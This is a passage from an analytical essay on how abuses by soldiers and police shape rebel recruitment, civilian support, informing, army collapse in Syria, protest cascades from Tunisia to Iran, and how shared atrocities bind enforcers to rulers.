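One in three is still a large share, but it does not show how much abuse raises the chance that someone will join. Suppose that 100 of a district's 10,000 young men join the rebels, and that 34 of them had lost a relative to government forces. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had lost a relative this way, 3.4 per cent of the bereaved joined, compared with 0.7 per cent of the rest. If 3,400 had, both groups joined at the same rate of 1 per cent, and there is no sign that abuse made a difference. These figures are invented, but 3,400 bereaved out of 10,000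 is plausible in a war zone.

UNDP also interviewed people who had never joined, and comparing the two groups shows why recruits' explanations should be treated with caution. A quarter of the volunteers gave employment as their main reason for joining, but UNDP found no significant correlation between unemployment and susceptibility to recruitment. Similarly, 58 per cent of the volunteers had little or no trust in their national government, but so did 50 per cent of those who had never joined.

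The former recruits had surrendered, applied for amnesty or been taken into government custody. They may prefer to say they joined because of injustice rather than for money or adventure, although fear of their captors could also keep them from criticising the government. A killing or an arrest is also easier to remember than a gradual drift towards a group. Of the male recruits, 61 per cent had joined with a friend, and some might have followed that friend anyway.

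Rebel groups can also lose members when they commit abuses. Of those who had left a group, 68 per cent said a main reason was that they disagreed with its actions.

### Whom Afghan villagers blamed

Most people who turn against a ruler never join a rebel group, so researchers have also tried to measure support. Asking villagers in a war zone which side they favour is dangerous and unlikely to produce honest answers. *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Imai and Blair, 2011) therefore measured support indirectly. In January and February 2011, interviewers described four proposed reforms to 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mainly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan where the Taliban insurgency was strong. One proposal was to build new prisons and train more judges.

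The researchers randomly divided the men into three groups. One group heard the proposals with no backer named, another was told they came from the Taliban, and the third was told they came from "foreign forces", meaning the NATO-led coalition ISAF. Both sides had in fact publicly backed all four proposals. If men liked a proposal more when they heard the Taliban's name, the difference measured support for the Taliban without requiring anyone to declare his allegiance.

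Before hearing the proposals, 37 per cent of the men said that ISAF had injured them or their families, or damaged their property, in the past year, and 33 per cent said that the Taliban had. Men who reported harm by ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more, while men who reported harm by the Taliban supported it only slightly less and did not support ISAF any more. The shift towards the Taliban among men harmed by ISAF was larger than the shift towards ISAF among men harmed by the Taliban by 0.42 standard deviations on the researchers' scale of opinion, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.81. The size of the asymmetry is quite uncertain, though Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) report the same pattern in the published version.

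Lyall and colleagues suggest that people blame circumstances when their own group harms them, but blame bad character when outsiders do. If they are right, abuse should lose a ruler the most support where his enforcers are strangers to the population. Harm by ISAF also had little effect on support for the Taliban among tribes already on the Taliban's side. Support rose among the other Pashtun tribes, where ISAF still had support to lose.

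Compensation seemed to help. ISAF sometimes paid a family about $2,500 for a death or damaged property, and victims it approached this way were 0.91 standard deviations less favourable to the Taliban than victims it did not approach. This almost cancelled the effect of the harm. But ISAF approached only 16 per cent of the people who said it had harmed them, and its units tended to avoid villages where they expected armed resistance, so they may have paid the families who were easiest to win back. The Taliban approached more than 60 per cent of their victims, typically with a funeral speech praising the dead and small monthly payments or supplies such as kerosene.

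The main difficulty is that the researchers randomised the endorsements but could not randomise the harm. A man who already hated ISAF may have been quicker to blame it for a ruined wall, or even for a bomb that the Taliban had planted. In its own records, ISAF attributed 89 per cent of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban, whereas the split in the interviews was nearly even. The records left out property damage, so they are not a full check. Still, the amount of recorded violence near a village had no consistent relationship with its people's attitudes. People's existing support may have influenced whom they blamed, which would explain some of the apparent effect of harm on support. This would also be a problem for a ruler, because he could lose support over abuses his men did not commit.

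### Tips in Iraq

In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro studied violence rather than civilians' opinions, using precisely located records from Iraq between 2004 and 2009. Insurgents attacked more after the American-led Coalition killed civilians. They attacked less after killing civilians themselves, except in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had most of its support. That exception resembles the Afghan result, since in both countries sympathisers seem to have forgiven much of the harm insurgents did.

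Condra and Shapiro think information explains the pattern. An insurgent who plants bombs in a city lives among people who could report him, and he can work more freely if they are too angry with the Coalition to do so. In a 2010 draft, they found that the effect lasted less than four weeks and was strongest in mixed and highly urban districts. Their explanation fits these results better than recruitment does, because new fighters would presumably not go home after a month. But a Coalition offensive could have led to both civilian deaths and insurgent attacks in the same district, and the records of violence did not show who was informing on whom.

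*The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) provides more direct evidence, from declassified data on the tips that Coalition forces in Iraq received. Tips became less frequent after government forces accidentally killed civilians and more frequent after insurgents killed them. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, found that Afghans, too, gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents had harmed civilians. This can be consistent with the survey in which Taliban violence won ISAF no support, because a villager can report the man who mined his road without liking foreign soldiers any better. The survey also covered only Pashtun-majority provinces.

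Lost tips can cost an army more than they first appear to, because an army with fewer tips makes more mistakes. Suppose it carries out 100 raids a month. With a tip, it has an 80 per cent chance of raiding the right house, and without one, 40 per cent. If it gets *T* tips, the number of wrong raids is

*W* = 0.2*T* + 0.6(100 − *T*) = 60 − 0.4*T*.

Suppose also that 96 people would each give one tip a month, but that every wrong raid silences one of them. The army then settles at 60 tips and 36 wrong raids a month. Now its soldiers start stealing during searches, and 12 more people stop talking. With fewer tips, the army raids more wrong houses, which silences more people, until it settles at 40 tips and 44 wrong raids. The stealing therefore reduces tips by 20 a month, 12 directly and eight through the extra wrong raids.

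The real studies counted deaths, most of which the Coalition did not intend, so they cannot show how much theft by soldiers would reduce the number of tips. Theft does less harm than killing, but it is harder to excuse as an accident.

### Shelled villages in Chechnya

Jason Lyall, who later led the Afghan survey, found in Chechnya that brutality could reduce rebel attacks. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not. The comparison is more convincing because much of the shelling seemed to follow no military logic, so the Russians were not just choosing villages where they expected trouble. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others.

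The Chechen and Iraqi findings could both be right. Lyall counted attacks and did not measure loyalty. Villagers under fire may have hated the Russians and still pressed the rebels to stay away, or had no food and shelter left to give them. The Russians may also have lost less by angering civilians. The Coalition in Iraq relied on civilians to identify insurgents, so losing their help did real damage, whereas an army that shells villages more or less at random does not need informants to choose its targets. Chechens also had good reason to fear more shelling, while Iraqis could see that the Coalition was at least trying to limit civilian deaths.

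Comparing two wars cannot show which of these differences mattered. The Chechen study is good evidence that abuse does not always increase rebel attacks, at least in the short run. It is weaker evidence that a ruler can safely tolerate looting or extortion, because a robbed village can usually still shelter rebels and has a new reason to do so.

### The collapse of Assad's army

Enforcers who pursue private aims can also harm other soldiers. On 27 November 2024 Syrian rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham launched an offensive towards Aleppo. They took the city two days later, and by 8 December they were in Damascus and President Bashar al-Assad had fled. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* puts the rebels at 20,000 to 30,000 and the government troops at 60,000 or more. Many of those troops barely fought. The commander of Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old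 conscript at an outpost near Idlib, phoned from behind the lines and ordered the men to stand their ground. Al-Khouli instead cut off his phone's connection, swapped his uniform for ordinary clothes and left without his rifle.

Khouli described his service in Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* (2024). He said he earned $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on food, because the army's rations were often stolen before they reached him. The army had kept him long past his 18-month term and jailed him when he deserted. Comrades with $100 bribed officers to release them from duty. Reuters could not independently verify his account, but its other sources also described officers who took bribes to release men, or who sent soldiers home and collected their salaries. These accounts and New Lines Magazine's interviews with soldiers give an idea of how empty some units were.

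| Unit | Expected strength | Actual strength |
|---|---|---|
| Khouli's outpost | 9 | 3 |
| Khouli's wider unit | 80 | 60 |
| A platoon near Aleppo | 30 | 8 |
| A Republican Guard brigade | About 1,000 | Less than half |

These are individual recollections, and nobody has established the army's overall shortage. Bribery was only one cause. In the Republican Guard brigade, men and officers went on leave and did not come back.

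Selling leave made sense for an officer, who got $100 at once or the missing man's salary every month. The empty post would matter only if the rebels attacked, which they had hardly done since a truce froze the front in 2020. Assad was paying for nine soldiers and getting three. His officers had no reason to tell him, and Colonel Makhlouf Makhlouf told Reuters that anyone who complained about corruption was questioned at a military court. The sale of leave is the clearest link between private gain and the army's failure, since each absence sold took a soldier off the front line. Each empty post also made flight more tempting for the remaining men. Khouli recalled that when the others saw one person run, they threw away their weapons and ran too.

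The effect of robbing civilians is harder to trace. The Fourth Division, an elite formation under Assad's brother Maher, was notorious for charging traders at its checkpoints. A soldier who profits from a checkpoint has little reason to die for it, but he has reason to defend the government that lets him keep it. There is little evidence on which motive prevailed in November 2024. The damage may have been mainly political. In *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, Sayigh (2024) lists businessmen who suffered repeated shakedowns and takeovers among the groups Assad had alienated.

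Low pay had causes besides theft. American sanctions and a fall in foreign aid hurt the economy. Assad roughly doubled military salaries in 2021, but inflation soon wiped out the gain. Soldiers also resented reports, which Reuters could not verify, that his close family was growing immensely rich.

The strongest rival explanation is the loss of Assad's allies. Iran and the militias it backed, including Lebanon's Hezbollah, had supplied the army's best fighting units and much of its command structure. Many Iranian advisers left in the spring of 2024 after Israeli air strikes, and most of Hezbollah's men left in October to fight Israel in Lebanon. Russia, busy in Ukraine, sent some aircraft but could not replace the forces that had left. Officers had been stealing for years, even when the army was winning major battles with its allies' help, so corruption alone can't explain why the army collapsed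 when it did. Sayigh suggests that senior commanders gave up once they sensed that Assad could no longer obtain foreign support. Even men implicated in the regime's crimes did not fight for it, which is a separate puzzle.

Leadership also failed, so even if honest officers had put more men in the trenches, those men would still have lacked a plan. A senior officer told New Lines Magazine that two rival generals had been competing for command around Aleppo, and that the high command rejected a plan to refill the ranks by pardoning deserters. After Aleppo fell, more than 6,000 troops waited at an air base for orders to form a new line, then scattered because their commander could not be found. Near Hama, some 30,000 soldiers outnumbered the rebels advancing from Idlib, but some commanders received orders to withdraw while another received orders to fight. Rebel drones also caused panic.

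Corruption probably contributed most by making the army so dependent on its allies. Hezbollah and the Iraqi militias did not trust Syrian units with important operations, and some militiamen pitied the soldiers and invited them to share their meals. A single soldier could have mixed motives. Zuhair, who had served in army logistics and fought for Assad for years, had watched officers steal and sell generators and fuel. He cheered when the rebels advanced, but he also had cousins among them.

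## Single abuses that set off mass uprisings

A single abuse occasionally brings crowds onto the streets within days. On 17 December 2010 a municipal inspector in Sidi Bouzid, a poor town in central Tunisia, confiscated the goods of a fruit seller named Mohamed Bouazizi. He set himself on fire outside the governor's office the same day and died on 4 January 2011. No ruler would knowingly have risked his presidency to confiscate a street seller's fruit, but ten days after Bouazizi's death President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, who had ruled for 23 years, fled the country.

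People who live under an abusive police force already know about the abuse, so news of another case is not enough to set off an uprising. In the cases that become famous, the public usually knows the victim's name and face, and many people can imagine themselves in the victim's place. There is usually a photograph or video that spreads faster than officials can suppress it, and a grievance that many people share. Often an official then lies about the death or insults the victim. Before the lie, the ruler can still blame the officer, but once the police or a ministry has defended the officer with a false story, people who were angry with one policeman have a reason to be angry with the government.

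### A crowd of 100 people

A small event can produce a large crowd, just as one soldier's assault can draw in the rest of his unit. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard explanation. People differ in how many others must join a protest before they will, because some care more about the cause or fear arrest less, and each extra protester makes arrest less likely for the rest.

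Imagine 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. Let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. If *r* people are rioting now, the number rioting at the next step is

*r*(next) = *F*(*r*).

In this crowd *F*(*r*) = *r* + 1, so the riot grows by one person at each step. The man with threshold 0 breaks a window, the woman with threshold 1 joins him, and eventually all 100 take part.

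If someone with threshold 2 replaces the woman with threshold 1, the first man still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. *F*(1) is now 1, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter says newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

Suppose the second crowd hears that police have beaten a young man to death, and the news lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1. All 100 now riot. The killing can set off the riot without outraging everybody, because most people join once they see enough others rioting. A ruler therefore can't tell from quiet streets how close he is to an uprising.

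Real crowds are probably less delicate than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people act slightly at random, so that someone whose threshold is *T* per cent joins with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*))),

where *L* is the percentage already taking part and *m* sets how strictly people follow their thresholds. With *m* = 0.2 and one person rioting, each of the two people with threshold 2 has a 45 per cent chance of joining. Adding up the chances for the whole crowd gives about four rioters at the next step, so the missing threshold no longer stops the riot. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness removed most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model. It could also start a protest in a group that had too few instigators. On their account an uprising depends less on one person's temperament and more on how strongly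 people feel, which makes a widely shared grievance more important than the particular spark.

### Five cases

Five cases from the past 16 years show how much the facts differ.

| Victim | What enforcers did | What people disputed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaled Said, Egypt, June 2010 | Two policemen beat him to death | Police said he had choked on a packet of drugs | Mass protests from 25 January 2011; President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February |
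| Mohamed Bouazizi, Tunisia, December 2010 | An inspector confiscated his goods | Whether she slapped him | Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011 |
| Mahsa Amini, Iran, September 2022 | Morality police arrested her over her hijab, and she died in custody | Officials blamed an illness; her family said police had beaten her | Months of protest and hundreds of deaths; the regime survived |
| Albert Ojwang, Kenya, June 2025 | Police arrested him over online posts, and he died in custody | Police said he had hit his head against a cell wall | Protests in which dozens died; a deputy police chief stepped aside; the government survived |
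| Affan Kurniawan, Indonesia, August 2025 | A police armoured vehicle ran him over | Whether the crew knew they had hit him | Riots in many cities and about ten deaths; lawmakers lost some perks; the government survived |

Nobody ever established that the slap in Sidi Bouzid happened. The inspector, Faida Hamdi, denied it. Ben Ali had her arrested while the protests were growing, and she spent about four months in detention. A court dropped the case in April 2011, after Bouazizi's mother withdrew her complaint. Bouazizi had not finished secondary school, though many reports called him an unemployed university graduate. Tunisians readily believed both the slap and the degree, perhaps because they knew plenty of unemployed graduates and had met plenty of rude officials. People could see his family's protest outside the local government building for themselves, because a relative filmed it and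 Al Jazeera broadcast the footage.

In Egypt, the proof was a morgue photograph of Said's broken face. State forensic examiners twice supported the police story, but few people who had seen the picture could accept it. A Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said" gathered hundreds of thousands of followers and helped to organise the protest of 25 January 2011, the national Police Day holiday. The protest came more than seven months after the killing and 11 days after Ben Ali fled Tunisia, so the death alone does not explain it. Said's death gave the organisers a cause and an audience, and the success of the Tunisian uprising probably persuaded many Egyptians that a protest could work.

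The morality police accused Amini, a 22-year-old from Iran's Kurdish community, of wearing her hijab incorrectly (Global Issues, *Iran protests*, 2025). Any Iranian woman could have been stopped for the same thing, so the grievance was widely shared. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran later concluded that physical violence in custody had led to her death. Amnesty International found that the authorities responded to the protests with murder, torture, rape and enforced disappearance (AFP, *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests*, 2026).

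Kenyan officials said that Ojwang, a blogger whose posts had angered a deputy police chief, died after hitting his head on a cell wall. Within days, a government pathologist ruled that out, having found head injuries, compression of the neck and bruising that pointed to an assault. Protests over his death then overlapped with the first anniversary of Kenya's 2024 tax protests, in which police had shot demonstrators. Most of the people who died in the protests of June and July 2025 were at demonstrations with several causes, so nobody can say how many people would have protested over Ojwang's death alone.

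The Indonesian case fits the pattern least well. Protests over a housing allowance for members of parliament, worth about $3,000 a month, had begun three days before a police vehicle hit Kurniawan, a 21-year-old motorcycle taxi driver. His death made the protests much larger and more violent. Officials also did not sustain a lie about the death. The national police chief apologised within hours, and President Prabowo Subianto criticised the officers and visited the family. But video of the vehicle driving over Kurniawan had already spread, and Indonesia has a very large number of motorcycle taxi drivers, many of whom identified with him. The quick apology may have helped Prabowo keep his post, but people still went out to protest.

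The shared grievance is the only factor clearly present in all five cases. Two of the five rulers fell, within a month of each other, and the first fall helped cause the second. Two linked falls are too few to show whether apologising, lying or sacrificing the officer works best for a ruler.

### Abuses that set off nothing

These cases are famous because of what followed, which makes them a poor guide to what usually follows an abuse. In March 2010, nine months before Bouazizi, another Tunisian street vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, burned himself to death in the coastal city of Monastir after a dispute with the municipality. People in the city were angry, but no national uprising followed. Kenya's police oversight authority counted 20 deaths in custody in the four months before Ojwang's, and few people outside the families could name those victims.

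Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people die in custody, and that 200 of these cases have a sympathetic victim, a shocking picture and an official lie. Two of the 200 lead to uprisings, and none of the other 800 does. A death with all three features then has only a 1 per cent chance of starting an uprising. But someone who studied only the two uprisings would find all three features in both, and might conclude that together they are enough to start one.

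A better approach is to begin with the violence and see how often it backfires. *Explaining political jiu-jitsu* (Sutton, Butcher and Svensson, 2014) examines cases from 1989 to 2011 in which governments used extreme violence against unarmed protesters, and compares those that backfired with those that did not. When a protest campaign was organised before the killing, participation was more likely to grow afterwards and members of the security forces were more likely to defect. Organisation made no difference to the reaction abroad. Among campaigns already under way, those with their own media, printed or online, were more likely to gain support at home and abroad.

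Sutton and colleagues also identify a selection effect in the standard dataset of protest campaigns, which they combined with the records of killings. The dataset leaves out protests that never grew into campaigns, including those that police crushed on the first day, so a study that used only this data would tend to overestimate how often repression backfires. The researchers cannot show from their results that having an organisation causes the backlash, since people may organise most where they are already angriest. But the results fit Egypt well, where Said's supporters had seven months and a popular page to help them prepare.

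Steinert-Threlkeld, Chan and Joo (2022), in *How State and Protester Violence Affect Protest Dynamics*, studied how the severity of police violence affects the size of the next day's protest. They collected photographs posted on Twitter during waves of protest in 24 cities in Hong Kong, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Venezuela. To train their software, they paid people to pick the more violent photograph in each pair. The software then scored the state violence in each photograph from 0 to 1 and counted faces to estimate the protest's size. The data cover 4,143 city-days, including quiet ones.

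Protests grew after mild police violence and shrank after severe violence. At a violence score of about 0.3, the next day's protest was 137 per cent larger than it would have been without violence. Above that score, protests got smaller as violence increased. Only 77 of the 1,467 city-days with protests had an average score above 0.3, so police violence in these cities was usually mild enough to enlarge protests. Violence by protesters had a much weaker, opposite effect.

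The fitted curve is a parabola that peaks at 0.3, which implies that protests fall below their no-violence level only at scores above about 0.6. A government that moves from mild to moderately severe violence would therefore still face a larger crowd than if it had used none. Very few days in the sample were that violent, though, so this part of the curve is largely extrapolation. The study is also observational. Police may use more force when they expect a protest to grow, and people choose which photographs to share. To check whether the choice of photographs skewed the results, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues dropped duplicates, automated accounts and users with unusually many or few followers, and the pattern mostly held.

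They explain the curve by expectations and emotions. If the police are less brutal than people feared, bystanders decide that protesting is safer than they had thought. Mild violence also makes people angry, while severe violence mostly makes them afraid. *Why Do People Join Backlash Protests?* (2018), by S. Erdem Aytaç, Luis Schiumerini and Susan Stokes, tested the role of emotion more directly with a survey experiment in Turkey, where harsh policing of a small sit-in at Istanbul's Gezi Park had led to huge protests in 2013. It found that emotional reactions to police violence, rather than new information about the government or the protest's chances, seemed to make people willing to join. The paper cautions that information may matter more in dictatorships, where people know less about their rulers.

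*Protests and Repression in New Democracies* (2017), an earlier article by the same three scholars, used surveys and interviews from Turkey, Brazil and Ukraine to examine what governments do after repression backfires. Governments with secure electoral support felt freer to keep using harsh measures, while those at risk of losing their voters tended to back down. Repression had backfired in all three countries, so the article can't show how often repression backfires.

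### Iran in January 2026

Severe enough violence can end even a very large uprising. In Egypt in 2013, the army's first attempts to clear crowds protesting a military coup only made them grow. On 14 August, after six weeks of protest, the security forces killed at least 1,000 people at two protest camps, and military rule returned. Iran is a more recent and much bloodier case.

Worsening economic conditions led to the Iranian protests that began on 28 December 2025, according to JURIST's *UN resolution calls for investigation into Iran protest‑related human rights violations* (2026). The protests did not centre on a single victim. On 8 January the authorities cut off the internet and telephones, and the security forces carried out most of the killings that night and the next. The government regained control of the streets within about two weeks. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits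 of Authoritarian AI*, note that the automated street cameras the government had installed to catch women without hijabs did nothing to prevent the crowds. They attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias.

The number of dead remains uncertain.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 |
| Human Rights Activists in Iran, a monitoring group | 7,007 named, with 11,744 more cases under review |
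| Anastasopoulos and Lian | Possibly more than 30,000 |

The second figure is the safest minimum, because the group published names. If it confirmed every case under review, the total would be 18,751. Estimates of 30,000 or more come mainly from hospital tallies and leaked official documents that outsiders have not been able to check, although the government had cut communications and could more easily have hidden bodies. Iran International's *UN fact-finding mission urges Iran accountability for deadly crackdown* (2026) reports that in January the chair of the UN mission cited thousands killed and more than 24,000 reported arrests. In September the mission reported killings "on a massive scale in all provinces" and at least 221 dead children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

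Granovetter's crowd helps explain why such killing can work, if people can leave as well as join. Suppose all 100 people are in the square when the shooting starts, and it raises everyone's threshold by 10. Thresholds now run from 10 to 109, so the nine people who need a crowd of more than 100 go home. That leaves 91, which is too few for the next nine, and the departures continue until the square is empty. The shooting only has to frighten everyone somewhat, because each departure makes staying more dangerous for the rest. A communications blackout adds to the effect, since people who can't find out whether others are still protesting may assume they aren't.

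It is harder to say how long the fear would have lasted. Students were protesting again by 21 February. A week later the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader who had reportedly ordered the crackdown, died on the first day. His son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. The government kept punishing the protesters. Fox News (2026) reported that, two months into the war, the UN had counted nine people executed over the January protests. In August, *Five January protest detainees face execution in northeast Iran* (Heidarkhani, 2026) described five more who had been sentenced to death or were at risk of it.

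The regime has survived the protests and, so far, the war, so violence against crowds does not always backfire. But the regime had also killed hundreds of people to end the protests over Amini, and just over three years later it faced larger ones. Amnesty found the "same hallmarks" in the 2026 crackdown, on a wider scale. A ruler who relies on such killing may have to kill more people each time, and he needs enforcers willing to do it.

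### The ruler's yearly risk

Even if hardly any abuse starts an uprising, a ruler whose forces commit a great many of them runs a considerable risk. Suppose they commit 10,000 abuses a year and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of setting off an uprising. The chance of at least one uprising in the year is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 = 0.39.

The figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the true chance per abuse.

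| Abuses a year | Risk in one year | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 39% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 22% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 22% |

Halving the abuses nearly halves the risk in a single year, but over five years an uprising remains more likely than not. The ruler also cannot focus on preventing the abuses that would set off an uprising, since no one could have known in advance that the incident over Bouazizi's cart would do so.

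Suppose that a third of uprisings overthrow the ruler, and that he would pay $1 billion to stay in power. With 10,000 abuses already happening, one more raises the ruler's yearly risk of an uprising by about 1 in 33,000, an expected loss of roughly $10,000. The officer may have committed that abuse for a one-dollar bribe, and the chance that his own bribe will bring down the government is so small that he and each of his colleagues can reasonably ignore it.

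The calculation's least realistic assumption is that every abuse is equally dangerous at all times. Uprisings need a shared grievance, and grievances come and go with prices, taxes and elections. Suppose that one year in five is tense, that an abuse in a tense year has a 1 in 4,000 chance of starting an uprising, and that abuses in other years are harmless. The average chance per abuse is still 1 in 20,000, but the risk is now 92 per cent in the tense year and zero in the others. Halving the abuses in the tense year would still leave a 71 per cent risk, and the ruler would have to prevent nine in ten of them to reduce it to 22 per cent. He would have to do this just when rising prices were eroding his officers' wages and they most needed bribes.

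## Atrocities that bind enforcers to the ruler

A policeman who has shot protesters has reason to fear any government they might form. His crimes can be useful to the ruler, because he has less to gain by deserting if he expects punishment after the regime falls. There is fairly good evidence that such guilt makes rulers cling to power, but much weaker evidence that it stops the men who do the killing from deserting, and many of them have deserted.

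### Staying or leaving

Let *S* be what it is worth to an enforcer to go on serving, and *L* what it is worth to leave, allowing for the risk that the ruler catches him as a deserter. If he has committed crimes, someone may also punish him for those after he leaves. Call the chance of this *p* and its cost to him *C*. He stays if

*S* > *L* − *pC*.

Suppose an enforcer values serving the ruler at 10 and leaving at 15. If he has committed no atrocities, he leaves. But if he has tortured prisoners, and leaving carries a 20 per cent chance of a punishment he values at −100, leaving is worth only 15 − 20 = −5 to him, so he stays.

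But staying carries a risk of punishment too, since the regime may fall while he is still in its uniform. Let *W* be the value of the job itself and *f* the chance that the regime falls and its successors punish him. Then

*S* = *W* − *fC*.

With *W* at 10, the torturer stays only while *f* is below 15 per cent. If he comes to believe that *f* is 50 per cent, staying is worth −40 and leaving is still worth −5. An innocent man would prefer leaving by 5 points, but the torturer prefers it by 35, so the guilt that kept him in service while the regime looked safe now gives him an extra reason to leave.

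| Event | What changes | Effect on a guilty enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| He commits an atrocity | *C* rises from zero | Holds him if *p* exceeds *f*, otherwise drives him out |
| The opposition pardons men who leave early | *p* falls | Draws him out |
| The opposition promises to pardon everyone | *p* and *f* fall | His guilt hardly matters |
| A safe country will take him at any time | *p* and *f* fall | His guilt hardly matters, and he can wait until the last moment |

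The chance that the regime falls, *f*, also depends on what other enforcers do. If all of an enforcer's comrades stay, *f* might be 5 per cent, and he stays too. If they all leave, it might be 90 per cent, and he leaves. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* models repression as a coordination problem in which agents disobey an order if they expect others to disobey. A force whose members are guilty of atrocities could therefore hold together for years, then collapse within a week once they expect each other to leave.

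### Blood cement

Leo Alexander, an American psychiatrist who advised the prosecution at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors, gave a well-known account of how the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, used crime to bind members it suspected of disloyalty. Alexander (1949), in *Medical Science Under Dictatorship*, wrote that these members had to clear themselves by taking part in a crime, which tied them to the organisation irrevocably. He wrote that the SS called this "blood-cement" and that criminal gangs everywhere had long done the same.

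His two examples are doctors. Karl Gebhardt came under suspicion because he had not given sulfonamide drugs to Reinhard Heydrich, an SS general who died of an infected wound. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told Gebhardt that he could clear himself only by running a large experiment on prisoners to test whether the drugs made any difference. Gebhardt and his collaborators then infected the legs of young women from the Polish resistance with gas gangrene. Sigmund Rascher had lost access to a research institute in Munich because he was suspected of communist sympathies, and he carried out lethal experiments at Dachau to win back the party's acceptance.

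Both men acted out of fear of the SS. Their cases help explain why people commit atrocities, but they are poor evidence that guilt keeps people loyal afterwards. Alexander cites no order or letter in which an SS leader said the atrocities were meant to bind members to the group, and he offers the story that Hitler found the term in a book about Genghis Khan only as hearsay. He also describes research into poisons for discreetly killing SS members suspected of disloyalty, which the leadership would hardly have needed if it had trusted shared guilt to keep them loyal. Rascher's crimes did not protect him from the SS, which arrested him in 1944 and shot him the following year.

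### Himmler and Saddam Hussein

Himmler's speeches in October 1943 in Posen, a Polish city under German rule, come closer to showing intent. On 4 October he spoke openly to SS generals about the extermination of the Jews. The extract in *Himmler's Posen speech* records him saying that most of them knew "what it is like to see 100 corpses side by side" (Yad Vashem's translation) and that they would never speak of it in public. Two days later he told senior party officials about the killing, said that they now knew, and asked them to keep it to themselves.

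Historians often read the second speech as an attempt to spread the guilt, so that no party leader could later plead ignorance or hope for separate terms from the Allies. The timing fits, because Germany was losing the war and some witnesses had escaped. The National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* notes that 60 to 100 Jews had escaped from the Treblinka death camp in an uprising that August. But when Himmler spoke of the killing in the first speech, he appealed to duty and to pride in having "stood fast", not to fear of what the Allies would do. Many of the generals had already taken part, so hearing about it could not make them much guiltier.

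Himmler compared the generals' work to 30 June 1934, when SS men had shot their own comrades on orders. The journalist Christopher Hitchens compared Saddam Hussein's purge of Iraq's ruling Ba'ath party to the same killings, according to The Conversation's *Saddam Hussein* (2019). On 22 July 1979, days after becoming president, Saddam sat before a meeting of party members while a colleague who had evidently been tortured confessed to a plot and named the other plotters. As guards led them out one by one, the remaining members began to chant their loyalty. According to the history blog Executed Today, 68 people were removed and 22 of them were sentenced to death. EBSCO's *Saddam Hussein Takes Power in Iraq* describes a court made up of ruling council members whom nobody had implicated. Saddam's regime then put some of the condemned men's surviving colleagues on the firing squads.

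According to The Conversation, taking part in the firing squads made the survivors complicit in Saddam's crimes. That result is not evidence of his motive, because he may have used the firing squads to terrify the survivors or test their obedience. It is also unclear whose punishment they would have feared. A later government would have prosecuted them for shooting Ba'athists only if it cared about the victims, and the best-known trials after Saddam's fall in 2003 concerned the killing of Shia villagers and Kurds.

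### Fear of punishment and loyalty to comrades

Men who have committed a crime together may also come to trust one another more, or feel that nobody outside the group would accept them. This bonding makes the group more attractive, which raises *W* or lowers *L*. A credible amnesty would remove a man's fear of punishment but would not undo the bonding. It is therefore easiest to tell bonding from fear when such an amnesty is offered, because men who stayed only out of fear should leave.

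The evidence for bonding comes mainly from participants' own accounts. Former fighters, for example, told Cohen that gang rape brought their units together. Himmler appealed to the same feeling when he praised his generals. Alexander does not separate this attachment from fear of punishment when he concludes that fear "of punishment or of ostracism by the group" often matters more than cruelty. A man who fears ostracism cares about his comrades, and he might still care about them after a full pardon.

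Comrades can also help one another refuse. In December 1941 the German authorities in the occupied Netherlands issued a mildly worded order that made doctors responsible for restoring patients' fitness as a "public task". The doctors unanimously refused and handed back their licences. When the Germans sent 100 of them to concentration camps, the others looked after their families and still refused. Alexander credits the doctors' success to refusing the first small step, before they had any crime to hide. Their solidarity may have mattered just as much, but we can't separate the two effects using only one case.

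### Rulers who cannot retire

Fear of punishment is easier to study in rulers, because there are records of who went into exile. Idi Amin, whose regime killed several hundred thousand Ugandans, fled in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, on charges of human rights crimes, and other rulers could see that exile was no longer safe. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric (2018) used this change to test whether being guilty of atrocities makes rulers cling to power. He found that before 1998, rulers who had presided over atrocities went into exile at almost the same rate as other rulers, but since then they have been about six times less likely than others to go.

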